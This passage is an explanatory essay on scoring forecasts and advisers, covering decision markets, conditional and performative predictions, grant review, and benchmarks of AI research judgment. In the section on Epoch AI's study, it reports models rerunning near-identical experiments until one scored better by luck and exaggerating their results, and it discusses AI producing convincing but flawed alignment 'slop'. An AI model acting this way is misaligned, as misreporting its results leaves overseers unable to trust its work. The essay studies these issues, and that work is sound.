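Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose by lottery. The foundation could fund the better-looking vaccine with a probability of 90% and the other with a probability of 10%, then divide the Brier score by the probability of the choice it made. Xavier's expected score is then

0.9 × (score for A / 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for B / 0.1)
= score for A + score for B.

The probabilities cancel, so he can't gain by changing which vaccine the foundation is likely to fund. If he is honest, his expected total score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If he says 5% for A, his expected score for A rises to 0.24 + 0.55² ≈ 0.54, and his total to 0.63. Evaluators use the same reweighting to judge a new adviser from old decisions.

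The price is that the foundation must sometimes fund a vaccine it expects to fail. With a 10% chance of funding B, the overall chance of a licence falls from 60% to 55%. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of taking the worse option can be as small as the client likes, but in a market with many forecasters it can never be zero. (With one expert, there are exceptions, but they are rare.)

A smaller chance of taking a rejected option reduces the expected loss but makes the scores more erratic. If the foundation funds B on a 1% chance and B gets its licence, Xavier's Brier score of 0.81 becomes 81. Tests of rejected options also become rare. A client who makes ten decisions a year would test about one rejected option a year at 10%, and one a decade at 1%. It can take hundreds of forecasts to detect even a 10-point error.

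Forecasters also have to believe in the lottery. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that they don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. But a board that has just read that B will probably fail may be tempted to ignore a lottery that picks B. If Xavier expects that, he can go back to lying about the option he wants the board to reject.

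### Paying the adviser a share of the results

The foundation can avoid the lottery by asking only for a recommendation and paying Xavier according to how well it turns out. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that, apart from some edge cases, every payment scheme that keeps both the recommendation and the forecast honest amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's project.

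Suppose the foundation offers Xavier 100 shares, each of which pays $1 if the vaccine it funds gets a licence. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. If he recommends A, he should buy every share that costs less than 60 cents, for an expected profit of $17.70. If he recommends B, he should buy only the shares that cost less than 10 cents, for an expected profit of 45 cents. He expects to earn more by recommending A, so he does, and the number of shares he buys shows that he gives A about a 60% chance of success.

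The foundation learns less this way than from a full set of honest forecasts, because it gets no reliable forecast for B and can only reward Xavier for revealing the expected value of A. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a client can't also reward accuracy about other details, such as how widely the results might vary, without distorting the recommendation. In their example, the best action has several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to one particular bad outcome. An adviser whose pay depends on accuracy will recommend the bad action because its outcome is easier to predict.

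Shares align Xavier's interests with the foundation's, but his profits are a poor measure of his skill. He would earn more from clients whose projects were likely to succeed anyway, like Victor with his barely ill patients. An adviser who knows nothing would also accept free shares. And the proofs assume the adviser cares only about this payment, so they don't apply if Xavier also owns stock in the company developing B.

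### Decision markets

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using decision markets to collect forecasts from many people. Traders would bet on the outcome under each option, the decision-maker would use the prices to choose one, and the organisers would cancel all bets on the options not chosen. Hanson later extended the idea to government. Voters would choose the goals, and the government would use market prices to choose the policies most likely to achieve them.

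Chen and colleagues show how a trader could manipulate such a market. In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The forecasts are currently 67% for solar and 40% for wind. Yasmin, the last trader, agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 33% chance. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast.

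If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the organisers cancel the solar market and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the wind forecast down to 0%, the company chooses solar and she can expect a reward for her correction. The company then has a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

Yasmin's trick works because nobody trades after her. In a busy market, someone else could profit by correcting the wind forecast, so the danger is greatest when there are few traders or when trading closes at a known time. A lottery over the options would remove her incentive to lie. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead propose letting several experts buy shares in the project but not bet against it, because someone who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad option.

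Alexander notes that prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they must refund bets if the condition isn't met and partly because sports betting attracts more customers.

### "If it happens" and "because it happens"

Even honest conditional forecasts can mislead people about what an action would achieve. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027.

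To put numbers on this, suppose the economy in 2026 is equally likely to be weak or strong. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and a 20% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being weak the next year, and a strong one has a 20% chance of becoming weak. The chance of a weak economy in 2027 is then

- 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% if the Democrats win
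- 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% if the Republicans win.

Both conditional forecasts are correct, yet the election has no effect on the economy. If a coin toss decided the winner, the chance would be 45% whoever won. Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y | X) and the causal probability, in which someone sets X from outside, as P(Y | do(X)). A forecaster who answered 45% to both questions would be right about the effect of the election, but her expected Brier score would be worse by 0.15² ≈ 0.02 than that of someone who ignored causation and gave the conditional probabilities.

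Prediction markets can answer the causal question for some policies. A ministry can choose between two programmes by a lottery with known odds, which also keeps forecasters honest. The choice then depends only on the published forecasts and luck, so the conditional and causal answers agree. Alexander concludes that markets can't answer the causal question, because they can only pay out on events that people can observe. That is right for elections, but not for policies chosen by such a lottery.

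Defenders of decision markets could also reply that no lottery is needed if the decision-maker simply follows the prices, because traders then learn nothing new from the choice. But few governments would bind themselves that strictly. If officials might reject a programme after seeing a confidential report, their adopting it is evidence in its favour, and traders will factor that evidence into the "if adopted" price.

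Another approach is to break the forecast down by background conditions. In the example, someone who asks separately about weak and strong economies gets 70% and 20%, whichever party wins, and can see that the election makes no difference. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI systems could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which would be far too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the list leaves out a condition that affects both the decision and the outcome.

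### What AI systems can do with conditions

AI forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the company's system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in one run to keep the two forecasts consistent. Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. Alexander's account is second-hand and gives no scores, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. They would not guess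 whether the systems were better than an average smart person.

The Institute's more detailed evidence comes from Freeciv, the game in which Merrill and colleagues tested forecasts of growth and collapse. A researcher can save a game, change one thing in a copy, and let the computer players continue from both versions. The researcher can then compare how the two games turn out to see the effect of the change.

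Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used this method in two pilot tests. They froze games at turn 60 and either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. They had models forecast the game's future with and without being told about the change, then compared both forecasts with what happened in the changed game. All nine models scored better when they knew about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

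The models therefore adjusted their forecasts in a useful direction, but this was not a hard test. In a sample game, the richest civilisation had 455 gold at turn 60, so an extra 500 would obviously matter. The results also can't show how good the models are, because there is no solid comparison with people. Ten people answered 24 ordinary questions about the game, and even their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

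A further check on Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with one that changed nothing, so conditional phrasing alone did not hurt its accuracy. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score was 0.360, worse than always forecasting 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the content of the condition, but they do not explain how such a poor score fits with the gains in the main test. Perhaps the changed games were much harder to predict, and ignoring the change would have produced an even worse score.

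Lee and colleagues also propose replaying each position many times with different random numbers. If a civilisation survives in 700 of 1,000 replays, its chance of survival is close to 70%, and researchers can compare a forecast with that figure instead of a single outcome. Replays can help judge decisions too. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) has computer players finish games from saved positions, then uses the final scores to train a model to estimate which of two positions is better. The model's estimates give a player feedback long before the game ends.

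Another planned test would use questions about many unaltered games, such as how well civilisations did if they became republics without intervention. Prosperous civilisations might be more likely to become republics, so the answer could differ from the effect of imposing a republic. Comparing the two would show whether models can tell correlation from causation.

Freeciv has fixed rules and opponents that follow simple programs. Models' rankings on ordinary yes-or-no questions about the game correlated at 0.43 with their rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so the game measures some real forecasting ability. Nobody has yet shown the same for causal questions. Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world, which is plausible but untested.

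### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the outcome when the forecaster isn't advising anyone. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and the chance of a bank run becomes

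f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still right after people have reacted to it. Here the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The formula also gives the expected Brier score of any forecast.

| Published forecast | Chance of a bank run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
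| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The newspaper gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. The true chance of a run is then 94.6%, so the forecast is inaccurate, and it probably destroys a bank that would very likely have survived if the newspaper had put the chance at 10%.

Even a perfectly calibrated record can hide this kind of harm. If one newspaper gives each of a hundred such banks a 10% chance of a run, and another gives each of a hundred similar banks a 90% chance, both will be calibrated and can expect the same Brier score, but about nine times as many of the second newspaper's banks will have runs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also asks whether predictors that shape events are valuable just because their predictions look accurate.

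Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects events. But such a rule penalizes the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

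A developer can instead train the system to match the outcomes that followed its last forecast, without rewarding it for influencing them. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind converges if, among other conditions, outcomes don't react too strongly to the predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees to more cases. The resulting forecasts are honest, but the system may not reach the fixed point people would prefer. In the bank example, a system that starts at 55% will drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% will drift up to 90%.

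Some questions have no accurate forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. A forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low.

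The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both remain true after publication, as long as the forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision. If the public also reads the forecasts and stays at home, the conditions have to cover that too.

Conditional forecasts bring back Xavier's temptation to influence which forecast counts, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally fail here as well. One of their solutions is to estimate how far the forecast is from the true probability, instead of scoring it against a single outcome. For example, if two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ (each 1 or 0) have the same probability q, then

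(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

averages (p − q)², which is zero only for an accurate forecast. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both average zero, and a forecast of 100% would average about 0.003, so announcing a certain run would no longer pay. This requires two independent outcomes under the same forecast, which researchers can get in Freeciv by replaying the game but a government can't get from a single pandemic.

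## Judging research directions and strategies that never clearly resolve

If a research council decides in 2026 to spend most of its battery budget on solid-state designs instead of sodium-ion ones, people may still disagree in 2050 about whether it chose well. Nobody can go back and replay those years with a different choice, the way researchers can restart a game of Freeciv from a saved position.

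The council probably did not define success in advance. It may have wanted cheaper cars, a new domestic industry or a better understanding of materials, and its defenders can later point to whichever of these happened. Useful results may take decades. Nobody will have run the sodium programme on the same scale, so, as with most advice, there will be no alternative outcome to compare. The outcome will also depend on how well the laboratories were managed and on lucky discoveries elsewhere. National strategies are hard to judge for the same reasons. Historians still disagree about how much the American policy of containment contributed to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

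Even if everyone agreed on what success meant, each person chooses only a few research directions. Suppose 20% of Zoe's research bets succeed and 10% of Adam's do. If each picks a new direction every five years over a 40-year career, each makes eight bets. Zoe has only a 58% chance of ending up with more successes than Adam, with a 25% chance of a tie and a 17% chance that Adam will be ahead.

### How the verdict on neural networks changed

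In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns from examples. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the mathematical limits of such networks. One with only a single layer of adjustable connections cannot, for example, tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. By the early 1970s most research money had gone to other approaches, and Rosenblatt's looked like a mistake.

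Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with several layers. By the early 2000s it had faded again, because other methods were easier to analyse and often worked better. In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Today's leading language models are all neural networks, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

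The funders of the 1970s may have been right to spend their money elsewhere until computers improved. The 2012 network trained for almost a week on two graphics cards, using 1.2 million labelled images. The fastest computer of 1969 would have needed more than a thousand years to do the same calculations, and nobody had the images. But steady funding might have produced better algorithms by the time the computers were ready. Although we now know that neural networks can work, we still don't know whether they were the best use of research money in 1970, because that depends on what researchers would have done with the money.

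### Whether experts can recognise promising proposals

Grant reviewers make many more of these judgments than any one researcher. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score applications, and each score is converted to a percentile, where 0 is best. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the research that followed. Among applicants with similar backgrounds and publication records, a score 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The panels therefore seem to have noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show. Another economist, Lars Lefgren, told Science News in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers do, on average, have some ability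 to judge proposals.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. If one grant is picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

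The two results are closer than they look. The average grant in the full data had 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation between grants was 574. A 10-point difference in score therefore moves the expected citation count by less than a tenth of a standard deviation and accounts for under 1% of the variation. Fang and colleagues also found that scores accounted for about 1%. An effect that small can be useful to an agency that awards thousands of grants, but it is almost no help in predicting which of two good proposals will do better.

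Both studies also have a restricted range, because they cover only grants that the NIH funded. If reviewers are good at spotting hopeless proposals, that skill doesn't show up in the data, since hardly anyone carried out the hopeless proposals. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be among all applicants:

ρ = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²),

where r is the correlation in the selected group and U is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by that in the selected group. Among the grants with scores of 20 or better, r was about 0.09. Percentiles for all applications have a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 5.6 in this group, so U is about 5.2 and ρ comes to about 0.4. That would make the panels much better judges than either study suggests.

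The correction assumes that the same straight line continues through all the rejected proposals. It can't, because each extra point went with 9.6 fewer citations, and at that rate proposals in the worst half would average fewer than zero. The true correlation is probably below 0.4, but nobody can tell by how much without funding some of the rejected proposals. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and they did surprisingly well. But officials had made exceptions for them, presumably for good reasons, so they are a poor guide to how other proposals with similar scores would do.

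Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could pick the top 20% of proposals and choose among them by lottery. Including a few low-scoring proposals in the lottery would show what the panels are missing, but it would also mean funding some weak projects.

Conferences provide some of the evidence that grant agencies lack, because authors often publish a rejected paper elsewhere. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the AI conference NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence later counted citations to the 2014 papers and found, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021),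 that reviewers' scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. The reviewers could recognise poor papers but could not tell which of the good papers would matter most.

Grant reviewers also disagree. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers rate 25 applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different ones. This study has a restricted range too, since all 25 projects had won funding, some only after the applicants revised and resubmitted their applications.

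Disagreement among reviewers may especially hurt unusual proposals. According to *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that fund the proposals with the best average scores tend to pass them over.

### Recognition that comes decades late

These studies measure success by citations, which are themselves a provisional judgment. Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013, so the most recent grants had only about five years to accumulate them.

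Qing Ke and colleagues looked for papers that were ignored for a long time in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), which covers 22 million papers. For each one, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year it came out to its citations in its best year. Their "beauty coefficient" is

B = Σ (line − citations that year) / max(1, citations that year),

summed over the years up to the peak. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0. One with no citations for ten years and then ten citations in the next year scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. There turned out to be no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, since scores ranged continuously from low to very high. One of the highest belonged to Albert Einstein's 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on quantum mechanics, whose citations took off only in the 1990s.

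Delays also affect some kinds of research more than others. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) measured a paper's novelty by whether it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited after 15 years, but not in the first few years. A funder who judged researchers by their citations after three years would therefore tend to penalise those who took the most valuable risks.

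Neglect is still not a sign of quality. Sleeping beauties are by definition papers that people eventually noticed, and most papers that nobody cites presumably deserve to be ignored. An adviser whose strategy has failed so far can always say that it will work eventually, and is occasionally right. This makes it hard to say when a record is bad enough to stop trusting the adviser.

### What AI systems can do over hours and weeks

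*TastyBench*, a project on measuring research judgment in language models, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a good problem) from tactical taste (choosing good experiments and interpreting them correctly). Tactical taste is easier to test because experiments often give results within hours.

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which tests tactical taste using eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The AI being tested reads about the problem and describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one for every AI tested, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The tested AI then designs the next experiment, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

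Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the human baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that an AI reached in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Using the best human attempt put the AI at a disadvantage in one respect, because the AI's own result was an average over six runs per problem.

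Much of the recent progress is in speed. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

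Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature to see how original 540 of the AI solutions were. Most combined or adjusted known methods, and none contained a truly new component. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the test may not require invention.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test invention directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a new way of improving a trained model. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by luck, and both exaggerated their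 results.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a human idea that worked, and most new training methods presumably don't work. The study did not report how often human researchers would match it from the same starting point with the same resources. A single failure by each model is therefore better evidence of whether the models can already replace researchers than of how their judgment compares with a typical researcher's.

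Kirgis and colleagues gave the AI more freedom. They chose two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and one on detecting when data has changed, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each. Claude had six days and $3,000 of model usage per question to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed Claude's papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

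The AI did all the engineering, and many of its first ideas resembled the authors' own, but it gave up on them too early. For the personality paper, it had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours, but it settled on one after five hours. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later criticised, but the AI added caveats instead of changing direction.

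The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to show how often an AI would fail. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar mistakes, but newer models have come out since.

### Ratings before and after the work is done

Another way to test judgment is to compare ratings of an idea with the results of carrying it out. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from the AI or a human. Ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more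 than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, which suggests that the initial ratings had overestimated its ideas.

AI can judge ideas as well as produce them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether AI could tell which of two methods taken from papers had done better on a set of tests. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained for the task and given access to earlier papers was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, while 25 human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Ordinary models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, also did no better than chance. The trained system was right 64% of the time on unpublished ideas.

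This is useful for deciding which experiment to run next, but both ideas in a pair had the same goal, and a few test scores were enough to show which was better. An agency choosing between cancer prevention and cancer treatment has no such test.

### Whether tactical skill is evidence of strategic skill

In all of these studies, people chose the general problem and learned the result within hours or weeks. *rTaste* (2026) goes a little further by letting AI agents choose what to test, starting from a published paper. Nobody has tested whether an AI can pick the field that will matter most in 2050.

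Those who expect skill to carry over can point out that a research programme consists of many small decisions. Someone who designs informative experiments will find out sooner that a direction is failing, and will have more time and money left to try another. Knowledge of a field helps with both designing experiments and choosing directions, and more capable AI models tend to do better on many different tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version of four of their problems in which the AI was not told how it would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be chance. The human experts had known the scoring rule, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions. The model still showed some skill when it had to work out for itself what a good result would look like.

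Sceptics can reply that a short test rewards habits that are wrong for a long project. In a 40-hour contest it often makes sense to drop an idea that has produced nothing after a few hours, but a researcher with the same habit in 1970 would have dropped neural networks. Choosing a field also involves questions that never come up in a fixed task, such as which problems other people are neglecting and how society would use the answer.

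The clearest evidence comes from comparing two of the studies. On TasteVal's fixed problems, Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best expert attempts. The same model produced the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' experts rejected. On open-ended questions, it was still good at running experiments but bad at deciding which ideas deserved more experiments. That supports the sceptics only weakly, because the studies used different software and very different standards. TasteVal compared the model with experts who had a few days, while the two papers had taken months of work.

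The disagreement is about how strongly tactical and strategic skill are correlated. Suppose an AI is two standard deviations above the average researcher in tactical skill. If the correlation among researchers is 0.8, and AI systems follow the same pattern, the AI's expected strategic skill is 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.2, the figure is 0.4. Nobody can estimate the correlation without a measure of strategic skill, and evaluators rely on tactical tests because they lack such a measure.

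Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model of AI progress, assuming that the skill they measure grows just as fast in research at leading AI companies. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and say it would overestimate the speed of progress if skills such as choosing problems improve more slowly.

### When experts disagree about what progress is

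The council in the battery example could at least agree that a cheap, safe battery would be a success. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, often can't agree on what would count as success. Some of their work is empirical, such as measuring how often a model deceives its users. In conceptual alignment research, they try to answer questions that current experiments can't settle, such as what goals would be safe to give a system far more capable than people.

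In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places research on a spectrum by how easy it is to evaluate. Work that aims to improve a number is the easiest, ordinary experimental science is in the middle, and conceptual research is the hardest because people have to judge it mainly by argument. They can evaluate an AI's conceptual work by examining the argument itself or the process that produced it, including whether the AI is trying to mislead its readers. Carlsmith suggests automating empirical research first, partly because it could produce better ways to check whether an AI's conceptual work can be trusted.

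Critics doubt this would be enough. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), published a few months before Carlsmith's essay, that the greatest danger from early powerful AI is "slop", work that looks like a solution to people who can't tell the difference and leads them to build something dangerous. An AI could produce slop without intending to deceive, because its developers trained it on their own approval. Better experiments would help only if they tested the assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

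Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2022 about whether people can recognise good work of this kind. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people can't safely check the plans of a system much smarter than themselves. Christiano replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* that checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. That is plausible for most research, but in most fields people can eventually compare ideas with experiments, proofs or working products. Conceptual alignment research has few of these, so evidence from other fields is too weak to establish his claim here.

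Researchers disagree even about empirical proposals. For a benchmark, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of these proposals, and their initial preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgments increased agreement, but also excluded many of the disputed cases.

A track record depends on someone being able to tell which outputs were good. Suppose an AI writes a hundred arguments about the safest way to build superintelligence. Researchers who think gradual testing will reveal most dangers approve of 80, while those who expect the worst dangers to appear without warning approve of 20. A government could not use the average of 50 to decide how far to trust the AI, because the right figure depends on which group is correct about the danger.

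## Scoring judgments without waiting for the outcome

The council that chose solid-state batteries in 2026 will want to know long before 2050 whether to keep listening to the adviser who recommended them. Evaluators can score a judgment sooner by comparing it with a substitute for the final outcome, such as the adviser's other forecasts, other people's forecasts or an earlier event. A substitute is useful only if people who score well on it also tend to be right.

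Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known also helps with forecasts of disasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks a forecaster how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the forecaster is paid for accuracy only after the quarter ends, she maximizes her expected pay by saying 0%, because a bankrupt firm won't pay her whatever she forecast.

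### Consistency checks

Suppose Bella gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election. If she bets at those odds, she will pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for a similar contract on the Republicans. A trader who sells her both collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so he makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. This guaranteed profit, which economists call arbitrage, proves before anyone votes that at least one of her forecasts is too high.

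Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee. In their version the price moves as the trader buys and sells, so the profit is smaller. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. If one of the two parties is certain to win, Bella's forecasts score about 0.04. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, which is what 50% and 60% would score.

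Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had already tried four kinds of check on two OpenAI models. The table gives the share of cases with a large inconsistency (more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| What should agree | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 53% | 11% |
| Different wordings of one question | 31% | 12.5% |
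| Forecasts for successive years of a quantity that can only rise, or only fall | 42% | 16% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent models forecast better by comparing versions of eight language models on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions written from news articles. Across all ten consistency checks, more inconsistent models tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The most predictive check was whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that passed it more often tended to forecast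 worse.

Consistency and accuracy may be correlated because better models are better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency. Paleka and colleagues also built a system that adjusts a model's forecasts to remove arbitrage. It made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate. The newest model in either study was o1-preview, from 2024, so the correlations may not hold for 2026 models.

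A forecaster can pass every check and still be badly wrong. Sam gave a trend a 98% chance of lasting three months and a 45% chance of lasting ten years. The two forecasts are perfectly consistent with each other, but the second should have been 13%. Someone who answers 50% to every question also passes several of the checks.

Failing a consistency check is stronger evidence than passing one, but only about the forecasts involved. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero sometimes drastically changed its estimate of a player's winning chances when they rotated or mirrored the board. At least one of the two estimates had to be wrong, but the program still plays chess far better than any human.

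### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses two separate teams of people with good forecasting records. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to look hard for the truth, her best guess about their median is her own best guess about the truth. The method can therefore score answers to questions that will never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent.

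When forecasters are paid for agreeing with each other, each one's incentive to work hard depends on how hard she expects the others to work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers would earn the same prize if all three people gave it. In theory, recruiting at least one person whom the others know to be diligent stops the group from settling on a low-effort answer.

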